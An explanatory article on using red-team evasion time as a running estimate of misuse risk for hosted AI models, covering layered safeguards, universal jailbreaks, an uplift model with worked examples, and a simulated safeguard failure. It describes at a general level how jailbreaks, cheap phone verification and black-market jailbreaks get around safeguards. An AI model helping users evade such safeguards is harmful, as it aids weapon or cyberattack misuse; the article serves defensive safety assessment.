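# Red-team evasion effort as a running estimate of misuse risk in deployed AI models

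## Safeguards, red teams and the idea of measuring evasion effort

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. Developers worry most about severe cases, such as a person using a model to help build a biological weapon or attack the computer systems behind critical infrastructure. They guard against misuse with safeguards, which are all the measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. They also pay a group of testers, called a red team, to get past these safeguards and show how they did it. Evasion effort is the time, money or computation the red team spends before it succeeds.

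*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers keep measuring evasion effort for as long as a model is in use, and convert the result into a running estimate of the harm the model adds. The researchers came from Redwood Research (an AI safety nonprofit), the research programme MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

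Until the spring of 2025, developers could simply argue that their models were not capable of anything very dangerous. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic went further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the general public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, with looser ones, to people and organisations it has vetted. Keeping the model's most dangerous help from the public therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to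 get past.

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can intervene at several points. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with six layers of safeguards, which are easiest to understand by following a harmful request through the system.

An input classifier, which is a separate AI model, first reads the request. If the request looks harmful, the classifier rejects it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which the developer has trained to decline harmful requests (refusal training). If the main model answers anyway, an output classifier reads the request and the reply together and can still block the reply. A user who keeps triggering these checks faces a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human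 reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks, which the industry calls "know your customer" after the banking term, make it hard for a banned user to return under another name.

The last two layers, a bounty and patching, are meant to keep the others working. The bounty pays outsiders who report a jailbreak, which is an input or technique that gets the model to answer a request its safeguards should block. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets once their price falls to what a lone attacker might conceivably pay. For patching, the developer adds every discovered jailbreak to the training data of the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

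None of these layers is reliable alone. Refusal training changes a model's surface behavior but not its underlying capability, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledged in a June 2025 report. Human review is slow and hard to scale. Classifiers strict enough to stop everything harmful would also block too much legitimate work. Anthropic described this trade-off in July 2026 for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. It sets a "safety margin" in which it blocks requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which causes more false alarms.

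All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model, and the proposal by Clymer and colleagues covers only hosted models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it on their own machine, and the safeguards that depend on hosting largely disappear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models in general.

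### What a red team measures

A red team may consist of the developer's own staff, a specialist firm, academics with special access or members of the public who respond to a bounty. Unlike a benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing and look for its worst behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as the method's key advantage, but adds that failing to find flaws does not show that the risk is low. Teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, and results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

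The share of harmful prompts that the safeguards block is the most obvious measure, but it is not very informative. If they block 99 percent, a user has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on a single attempt, but a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts with the same odds. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals, which improves their odds, and developers ban accounts, which worsens them. Both effects change how long it takes to succeed, but neither necessarily shows up in the percentage of prompts blocked.

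Most people who test safeguards assume that determined users keep trying. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranks models by the strength of their safeguards, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The attacker may give up, be noticed by security staff, or find a model weak enough to break. On this view, developers need to know how much a successful attack costs, so FAR.AI reports its results in dollars.

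A pass-or-fail verdict has the opposite defect from a percentage, since almost every model fails. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Davies (2025) reported that the team had broken every model it had tried. One took about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Measuring time shows this improvement, which a pass-or-fail test would miss, though Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said that the team was working on better ones.

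### One harmful answer and a universal jailbreak

The definition of success also matters. People regularly post screenshots of chatbots saying something awful, which makes safeguards look weak. Davies separates these one-off results from universal jailbreaks, techniques that a user can apply repeatedly and get accurate harmful answers each time. Developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of dangerous topics, above all biological weapons. A screenshot and a developer's reassuring test report may therefore both be accurate, because a model can resist for hours on those topics and give way within minutes on another kind of forbidden request.

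Testers define "universal jailbreak" somewhat differently. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to reword any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards. FAR.AI counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Estimates of the effort a universal jailbreak takes therefore need to state their definition before anyone compares them.

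Reusable jailbreaks matter much more than one-off ones because most routes to large-scale harm are long. Someone with little training who wants to make a weapon has to get through many stages, and can get stuck at any of them. Clymer and colleagues count a project as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. One lucky answer does little for such a person, who would need to get past the safeguards again for each further question. A broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps, as Anthropic notes in a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

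Under an exception in the same draft scale, Anthropic would raise the rating of a narrow, unreliable jailbreak if a single output were grave enough, for example a new and critical flaw in widely used software. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open what to do about harms that unfold faster than a developer can react. Their approach suits slow projects that need a lot of help, and it should not be applied to all misuse.

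Even a universal jailbreak does not necessarily lead to harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a March 2026 paper on measuring how much models amplify harmful abilities, criticizes red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could put it to work. It adds that red-team reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. Evasion effort alone does not address either gap, so a developer has to combine it with other estimates to assess risk.

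### From principles to a safety case

The AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, had taken a first step towards this in February 2025 with its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for a developer. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use. These fall into system safeguards, which stop a user with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence that the safeguards work, from red teams among other sources, and has outsiders collect or check that evidence. Fourth, it plans regular reassessment. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough, and writes down why.

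The five steps do not set a threshold for adequate safeguards. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced the safety case paper in May, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it said the remaining difficulty was choosing a metric for safeguards and determining what threshold on that metric corresponds to a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues measure how long evasion takes, estimate how much that delay and trouble would reduce successful misuse, and express the remaining risk as expected harm per year, which a developer can compare with a limit set in advance.

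Clymer and colleagues present their work as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The format comes from other industries. It begins with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. For a weak model the argument can be short, since the developer only has to show that the model is unable to help much with misuse (an "inability" case). Clymer and colleagues assume that this argument is unavailable because the model without safeguards, which they call the pre-mitigation model, is dangerous.

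The top claim is that the model with its safeguards does not add risk above a threshold. Three claims support it. The first is that the model can add that much risk only by helping novices along the particular route to harm under study. The second is that, on that route, the safeguards and the developer's rules for responding keep the risk below the threshold. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The second claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the test requests resemble those a real attacker would make, and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in daily use. For quite a few of these narrower claims, the only evidence offered is "expert assessment". This is a weakness, but the format at least lets critics find it.

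While the model is deployed, the developer repeatedly updates its estimate of misuse risk. It has a red team attack the safeguards and records how much effort each harmful answer takes. It then uses those figures in a model of attackers and harm to estimate yearly risk, and compares the estimate with the risk threshold. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access, within a period set beforehand (one month in the example). The red team continues testing throughout, and its new results update the estimate.

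### Why one test before release is not enough

A pre-release red team is small and has limited time. After release, far more people can look for weaknesses, and they can raise the risk even if most of them mean no harm. If a hobbyist finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, everyone who reads the post can use it without having to find one themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, from August 2026, warns against publishing powerful jailbreaks because bad actors could use them to extract dangerous information before the developer has patched the model. Attackers' methods also improve. Davies said that each time defenders had made progress over the previous two years, AISI's own attacks had become more sophisticated in response.

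The system being tested also changes. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic retuned its classifiers to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. It also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had restricted. A measurement made on the older model and its safeguards therefore describes a system that many users no longer use. An old estimate can be wrong in either direction, since daily patching may mean that last month's estimate overstates the risk.

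For these reasons, Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue throughout deployment, possibly through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay people who report evasions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in September 2025 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI had also suggested that bounties could help keep safeguards effective after release.

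### Whose effort is it?

Developers cannot time real attackers, so they time hired testers instead, and the method depends on this substitution being sound. The attacker in the 2025 proposal is a novice actor, defined as a lone person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues claim that members of a well-built red team are on average more competent than such a person, have at least equal resources and are properly motivated. If so, a novice would need more effort than the testers did, and the estimate would err toward overstating the risk.

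Much of their design is meant to make this claim true. The developer hires contractors for their record at evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Bounty hunters earn money only when they succeed. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay a launch. Testers may take the harmful requests in any order and start with the easiest, which a real attacker with a project to finish cannot do. The testers also get at least as much information about the safeguards as the attacker has.

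It can still fail in several ways. Testers get bored, and they cannot break the law, so the developer has to ask experts to guess what illegal methods would add. A more basic problem is that the claim compares individuals. Ten testers may each be better than the typical novice and still miss something that one person among many thousands of outsiders finds and shares. To address this, the proposal has the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as an attacker might, but that works only if the testers find new techniques about as soon as attackers do. The claim also does not cover organised groups with expert members and large budgets.

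Errors on the cautious side also do harm. Clymer and colleagues worry that an evaluation with too many pessimistic assumptions will end up "crying wolf" and burden developers for no benefit. A developer whose red team needed forty hours to evade its safeguards therefore has to ask under what conditions the team's effort is a good proxy for an attacker's and, when it is not, whether the resulting estimate of risk is too high or too low.

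## Turning evasion time into a yearly risk estimate

Turning forty hours of red-team effort into an estimate of risk requires estimating how many people attempt this kind of harm, how long they are prepared to work at it, how much the AI model would help them and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues combine all of these in an uplift model, which calculates the yearly harm that a deployed AI assistant adds. They call it a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and chose it because it is easy to understand. A reader can follow a red-team result through the calculation and see where it affects the final figure.

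### From red-team sessions to an evasion cost curve

The developer first assembles a set of harmful requests. Ideally, these are the requests a novice would make while trying to cause the harm in question, in realistic proportions across the stages of the project. Nobody can list every route, so the developer picks a sample that covers the stages, with help from experts and from studies of how novices use AI models. Giving contractors real weapons questions is itself dangerous, so the developer may substitute safer ones, but then has to show that its safeguards refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real ones. The staff who build the safeguards must not see the requests, since they might tune the safeguards to the test.

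A red teamer takes a request from the pile and tries to get the information out of the guarded model, using any wording. They then submit the useful parts of the replies. A grader scores these from 0 to 1 by how helpful they are compared with the pre-mitigation model's answer. A vague or garbled answer scores low, even if no safeguard blocked it. Once the score is high enough, the red teamer moves on to another request.

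Clymer and colleagues considered three versions of this procedure. In the most realistic, red teamers do not know the right answer and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, much as a novice would lose time by following bad instructions. In the most cautious, they are given the answer and only need to get the model to produce it. In the main proposal, which lies between these two, red teamers do not see the answer but can submit once every five minutes, without penalty for wrong submissions. This is still easier than the novice's task, because a novice has no grader to check their answers.

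Each red teamer's record produces one evasion cost curve, which plots the total time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. The curve's shape matters as much as its height. If a red teamer spends thirty hours finding a universal jailbreak and can then use it freely, the curve starts at thirty hours and stays almost flat. If every request takes new effort, the curve keeps rising.

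Patching should make the flat curve climb, but it is hard to test. Between daily patches, a novice with a universal jailbreak could use only a few answers before turning to other work, whereas a red teamer could complete all the requests. During the test, the developer therefore also patches whenever a red teamer has fulfilled as many requests as a novice could use in a day, which the example sets at three. If red teamers find too few jailbreaks to test patching properly, the developer can make several variants of one jailbreak, give each to a different red teamer and see how well the patches block them.

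The developer separately measures how long users take to regain access after an account ban, has experts adjust this time to account for illegal methods, and adds it to the curve. The AI Security Institute says developers test safeguard components separately and then combine the results because testing all safeguards at once is often too difficult.

Judging by existing data, a ban costs a user little when the identity check behind it is weak. A team at the University of Cambridge tracked the price of text-message verification for fake accounts on online platforms over the year to July 2025. The average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, against $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards and photo identification rules raise the price. At the American price, a novice's maximum budget of $30,000 would buy more than 100,000 verifications. These figures cannot replace the ban test because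 they measure prices, not times. But if a developer relies on a phone check alone, bans will probably add little to the curve.

The last step combines the individual curves into one estimate for novices in general and extends it beyond the number of requests the red team fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues think this extrapolation is hard to get right, which is one of their reasons for testing continuously. A developer that tests only occasionally has to extrapolate further, and should do so more cautiously.

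Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had some success with the related problem of forecasting rare failures. They estimated the probability that each of many queries would produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. But their forecasts account for a growing number of queries, not for people who learn from refusals and developers who patch holes, both of whom change the curve while someone is trying to extend it.

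### The equations

The uplift model compares three situations: the developer has not deployed the assistant ("none"), the assistant is available without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and the assistant is available with safeguards ("post").

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt, in dollars, deaths or some other unit.
- T is the time an actor invests in an attempt. It differs between actors, so it has a probability density, f_T(t). This distribution is the actors' willingness to pay.
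- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the time-cost curves: the probability that an attempt succeeds, given an investment of time t, in each of the three situations.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, which is the combined evasion cost curve.

Only E(r) comes from the red team. Experts estimate a, D, T and p_none, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. The developer then calculates p_post.

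The yearly risk in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity and p standing for the success curve of that situation. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, short and long. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage. Uplift is the difference that the guarded assistant makes:

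uplift = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's Equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant, has a misprint. The integral contains p_pre, but the paper's definitions require p_none. As printed, the equation would make uplift the risk with safeguards minus the risk without them. That difference is never positive, so every deployment would seem harmless or beneficial.

The red team's result enters through the paper's Equation 4:

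p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice who makes Q requests a week takes r/Q weeks to make r requests, and then has a p_pre(r/Q) chance of success. With safeguards, the same novice gets the same answers and reaches the same chance of success, but takes E(r) longer. Safeguards therefore stretch the success curve along the time axis without lowering it. They reduce risk only because people eventually stop trying, and someone who stops after twelve weeks will have made less progress with safeguards than without them.

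### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose there are 10 attempts a year, of which 60 percent last 4 weeks, 30 percent last 12 weeks and 10 percent last 40 weeks, for a mean of 10 weeks. With an unguarded model, the chance of success is p_pre = t/400, where t is the length of the attempt in weeks, so a 4-week attempt has a 1 percent chance and a 40-week attempt has a 10 percent chance. With no AI model, the chance is a tenth of that, p_none = t/4000.

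Because both curves are straight lines, only the mean duration matters. The unguarded model leads to 10 × 10/400 = 0.25 expected successes a year, or one every four years. With no AI model, the figure is 0.025, or one every forty years.

Suppose safeguards add 4 hours of evasion to every request, and the novice makes 10 requests in a 40-hour week of ordinary work. Those requests add 40 hours of evasion, so everything takes twice as long. The success curve becomes p_post = t/800, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.125.

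If the novice instead has to find one universal jailbreak, which takes 7 hours and then works for good, the curve shifts to the right by 0.175 of a working week. The expected number of successes is then about 0.246, compared with 0.25. AISI's red team needed roughly 7 hours for the more robust of the two models that Davies described, and ten minutes for the earlier one. In this example, that improvement lowers the yearly risk by less than 2 percent.

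Novices are less skilled than AISI's red team. If a novice takes twenty times as long, the one-off effort is 140 hours, or 3.5 working weeks, and the estimate falls to about 0.163.

| Situation | Expected successes per year | Uplift (added successes per year) | Share of the unguarded uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 0.250 | 0.225 | 100% |
| 7 hours of evasion, once | 0.246 | 0.221 | 98% |
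| 140 hours of evasion, once | 0.163 | 0.138 | 61% |
| 4 hours of evasion for every request | 0.125 | 0.100 | 44% |
| No AI model | 0.025 | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying the third column by D gives the harm. If a success does $1 billion of damage, the uplift ranges from $225 million a year for the unguarded model to $100 million when every request takes four hours of evasion. A developer with a risk threshold of $150 million could deploy with either of the two stronger sets of safeguards but not with the 7-hour set.

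A four-hour delay that a novice faces 200 times in a 40-week attempt adds up to 800 hours, far more than a one-off delay of 140 hours. If the success curve is a straight line, a one-off delay shorter than the shortest attempt reduces the expected number of successes by a fraction equal to the delay divided by the mean attempt length. A recurring delay that makes all work take k times as long reduces it by a fraction of 1 − 1/k, however long the attempts last. One-off delays are also least effective against the most persistent people. The 140 hours use up seven eighths of a 4-week attempt but less than a tenth of a 40-week one, and the single 40-week attempt accounts for 0.1 of the 0.25 expected successes.

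Patches and bans are much more valuable than they first appear because they can force a user to repeat the work of evasion. Suppose a daily patch to the 7-hour jailbreak makes the novice spend another seven hours evading for every eight-hour day of work. Work now takes 1.875 times as long, and expected successes drop from 0.246 to about 0.133, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find than before. But if a small change restores the old jailbreak within minutes, the patch barely reduces the risk. A developer therefore needs to know how long the tenth and hundredth successes took, and a report that gives only the time to the first universal jailbreak omits the more important part of the curve.

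Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, because evasion takes some people longer than others, but Equation 4 needs a single number. The developer should run each curve through the equation separately and average the resulting risks, because averaging the curves first makes the safeguards look better than they are. Suppose half of the novices lose no time to the safeguards, while everything takes the other half three times as long. The average time doubles, as in the last set of safeguards above, but the expected number of successes is 0.167 rather than 0.125. Compared with doubling everyone's time, the fast half gains more successes than the slow half loses.

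### Safeguards as a single multiplier

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula. It multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability that one succeeds and by the harm per success, then adds up the results for different kinds of attack. But it does not model added time. Instead, it combines safeguards and access rules into one multiplier on the harm that AI adds. The paper sets this multiplier at 1 for a model that the public can reach through an ordinary interface. It is lower for a model restricted to vetted users and can exceed 1 for open weights.

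The last column of the table above is a similar multiplier, but Clymer and colleagues derive it from red-team data. Anterola and colleagues have to assume theirs, and they describe the evidence for it as the weakest in their cyber model. Under their illustrative assumptions, their multiplier would have to be about 0.015 to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. In the worked example, cutting uplift to 1.5 percent of its level without safeguards would require safeguards that make all work take almost nine times as long.

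The approach of Clymer and colleagues is better for a developer that has good red-team data, because it gives the developer something to measure and shows which kinds of safeguard are worth paying for. Without such data it offers little advantage, since a guess about E(r) is no better than a guess about the multiplier.

Defences outside the AI company fit into either formula. For example, using AI to find and fix flaws in critical software lowers an attack's chance of success, with or without an assistant, or the damage D if it succeeds. Halving D halves every uplift in the table without changing the evasion time.

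### A floor under the success curve

Equation 4 does not limit how much further evasion time can rise. If safeguards make all work take twenty times as long, then p_post = t/8000 and the expected number of successes is 0.0125, half of what it would be if the developer had never deployed the assistant. The uplift is then negative, and the developer could claim that releasing a dangerous model prevents one attack every eighty years.

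This makes no sense for an actor who is free to ignore the model. The error arises because the novice in Equation 4 keeps evading safeguards for every request, however long that takes. The correction is to use the larger of p_post(t) and p_none(t) for each length of attempt. Uplift then cannot fall below zero. In the example, it reaches zero when work takes ten times as long, after which stronger safeguards bring no further benefit.

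The developer has to make this correction for each value of t, not only at the end. If evasion takes a one-off 400 hours, or 10 weeks, the formula gives 4-week attempts no chance of success, although they would have a 0.1 percent chance without any AI model. This error is easy to miss because the uncorrected total, 0.09 successes a year, is still well above 0.025. With the correction, the total is 0.096.

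Even the larger of the two curves is only an approximation. Novices might do better than either curve suggests if they use the model for whatever it answers readily and look up the rest. They might also do worse than someone who never attempted evasion if they waste weeks on it before giving up.

### How much help is there to delay?

All of these results depend on the gap between p_pre and p_none, which the example sets at a factor of ten. The nearest thing to a measurement of this gap is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the others could also use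 leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received only laboratory safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models.

The AI models made no clear difference to the main result. In the group that had them, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without them. In one task, growing cells in culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

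They also plotted the share of participants who had succeeded by each day of the study, which is the kind of curve the uplift model needs. If the factor of 1.4 applied to the worked example, the unguarded model's uplift would be 0.01 successes a year instead of 0.225, leaving little for safeguards to reduce. Safeguards that made work take 40 percent longer would remove that uplift entirely.

Using those figures for a current model would be a mistake, though. The AI models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers' own assessments have changed a lot since then, as Anthropic's 2026 judgement about Mythos 5.1 shows. The trial was also short compared with a misuse attempt. Its 39 four-hour sessions add up to about four full-time weeks, the length of the shortest attempt in the worked example, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could do in 40 weeks.

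Results on written tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on difficult biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate. Since p_pre is the probability of actually causing harm, the laboratory result is closer to what the uplift model requires, and a developer that took its ratio from written tests would probably overstate the risk. The paper also found that the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. Novices evidently don't get all the help the models can give, even when nothing blocks them, so an estimate of p_pre that assumes they ask the questions an expert would ask will be too high.

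### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but believe developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Their belief is more plausible for some assumptions than for others.

Assumption 1 is that a novice can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on it. That is reasonable for biological weapons, where the laboratory work alone takes time, but much less so for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model from before 2026 completed it. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. When an agent can do most of the work, the person using it may need to spend very little time. The assumption is therefore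 not conservative for cyberattacks, because the attempts that the uplift model leaves out could account for most of the risk.

Assumption 2 is that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, evenly spread. The even spread doesn't matter for a yearly average. The fixed number is more doubtful, because a capable assistant may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack and let AI change four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor dominated across all nine types. Most of the estimates came from AI models simulating experts, so they are weak evidence about the size of each effect, but they make it hard to justify leaving out three of the four factors.

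In the worked example, suppose that each request takes four hours of evasion and that the assistant's release raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15. The uplift is then 0.1625 successes a year rather than 0.1. A cautious developer could assume 15 attempts both with and without the assistant, but that gives only 0.15, because it counts five attempts without the assistant that would not have happened.

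Assumption 3 treats each attempt as independent, which is surely false, since people share jailbreaks and learn from one another. The expected number of successes is still right as long as the average chance of success is right, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. But dependence makes bad years worse, because many attempts may succeed together, and a developer that looks only at the yearly average will not notice. It can also change the damage per success, since a first attack might inspire imitators or put everybody on guard.

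Assumption 4, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, is the hardest to defend. It understates the risk by excluding the possibility that AI helps people choose more destructive plans, which would raise D, the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues' general formula allows for this, although their main calculation also holds harm per success fixed. The assumption also overstates the risk by leaving out some benefits of safeguards. A ban or a report to the police can end an attempt, and fear of either may prevent one, but the uplift model includes neither effect.

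The uplift model also assumes that safeguards do not change how much time people are willing to spend. Some novices will give up after a day of refusals. Others will continue until they get the help they want, so safeguards that double their working time only delay their success. If all ten attempts in the example were made by people who persist, the doubling would leave the expected number of successes at 0.25 instead of halving it. There is no reason to think that the effects of the two groups cancel out, so a developer would need evidence about how real attackers respond to obstacles before calling this assumption conservative.

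A higher success rate among novices also does not raise the total risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Novices are presumably only one source of such outbreaks, so a developer should present the uplift model's output only as an estimate for one kind of actor on one route.

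Under Assumption 5, novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, but take longer because they have to evade safeguards. Letting the red team choose the order errs on the side of caution. But the novice in Equation 4 is unrealistically inflexible, because a real novice who gets stuck can skip a question, find the answer in a textbook or ask a different AI model.

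The last of these seems to be easy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where participants could switch between models, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the safeguards. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies and between types of risk, so a curve measured on one well-guarded model overstates the delay for anybody willing to use two. The delay may also overlap with other work. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial ran several tasks in parallel, and a novice who is waiting for cells to grow can spend that time on evasion without delaying the project. On balance, Assumption 5 probably understates the risk.

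The baseline also depends on whether it includes other models. "No AI assistant" could mean a world without AI or a world with every model but this one. In the second case, p_none already includes help from competitors' models, so a new model of similar ability adds little, however weak its safeguards are. Some developers reason this way. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI makes its risk assessment depend on what others do, through "marginal risk". This is a fair way to assess what one release changes, but if five developers each include the other four's models in the baseline, all five can report almost no uplift while their models together add a great deal.

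Assumption 6 is that novices aim for a fixed number of fulfilled requests per day and gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting this number at an upper bound for safety, which is right for the patching schedule. If the developer patches after every three answers in the test, but a real novice could use ten before the daily patch, the test overstates the effort evasion takes. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which suggests that three is low, although 23 is not an estimate of the number of harmful requests because many of the prompts were no doubt follow-ups or minor questions.

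In Equation 4, however, overestimating the request rate Q understates the risk, as long as p_pre stays the same. Suppose again that each request takes four hours of evasion, and that the developer assumes novices need 10 requests a week when they need only 5. Evasion then makes their work take 1.5 times as long, not twice as long, and the expected number of successes is 0.167 instead of the 0.125 the developer calculated. A cautious developer therefore needs two numbers, a high one for the answers a novice can use between patches and a low one for Q.

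## Simulating a safeguard failure and setting a deadline for response

The uplift model's yearly figure is based on the safeguards as they were when the red team tested them, and a single new jailbreak can suddenly make it wrong. Clymer and colleagues therefore add rules for when the developer must update the figure and what it must do if the figure rises. They also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards to check whether the developer would have enough time to react.

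### Three policies

Under the first policy, the developer tests the model and its safeguards before release and deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Under the second, testing continues for as long as the model is in use, and red teamers may spend months on it and use any jailbreaks that other people post or sell. Under the third, once an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to correct the deployment, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues call the length of this grace period arbitrary.

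The third policy relies on a prediction because if a developer waited for risk to cross the threshold, risk would stay above it for the whole grace period. The safety case therefore requires that today's risk estimate be below the threshold and that it stay below for at least another month even if every safeguard stopped working today.

Developers' own policies contain looser versions of these rules. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range, and to review that evidence at reasonable intervals. Its 2026 replacement keeps red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence as ways of continually assessing jailbreaks, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological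 Misuse* recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

### The "what if" simulation

The simulation follows a deployment day by day. Novices begin attempts at random times, and their chance of success grows along the post-mitigation curve. On a day the developer picks, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working for everyone. Attempts that begin after that day follow the pre-mitigation curve. An attempt already under way moves to the point on the pre-mitigation curve with the same chance of success and continues from there at the faster rate.

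In the worked example of the previous section, a novice facing safeguards that make all work take twice as long has a 1 percent chance of success after eight weeks. With an unguarded model, they would have reached 1 percent in four weeks. If the jailbreak appears at week eight, the novice proceeds as if they had just finished four weeks of unguarded work. After four more weeks they reach 2 percent, instead of the 1.5 percent they would have reached had the safeguards held.

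Clymer and colleagues ran many such simulations and combined them. In their example, risk levels off some months after release, climbs quickly once the jailbreak appears and then levels off again at a higher value. Risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a grace period of one month looks short enough. But they chose the parameters for illustration, so developers can't use the three-month figure to estimate the timing for a real model.

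The worked example, which is also invented, gives a less reassuring result. It uses 10 attempts a year, $1 billion in damage per success and a threshold of $150 million a year. The table counts each success when the attempt ends and shows how uplift rises after a universal jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards.

| Weeks since the jailbreak | Yearly uplift if safeguards had doubled working time | Yearly uplift if safeguards had tripled working time |
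|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $58 million |
| 2 | $125 million | $92 million |
| 4 | $150 million | $125 million |
| 12 | $190 million | $178 million |
| 40 | $225 million | $225 million |

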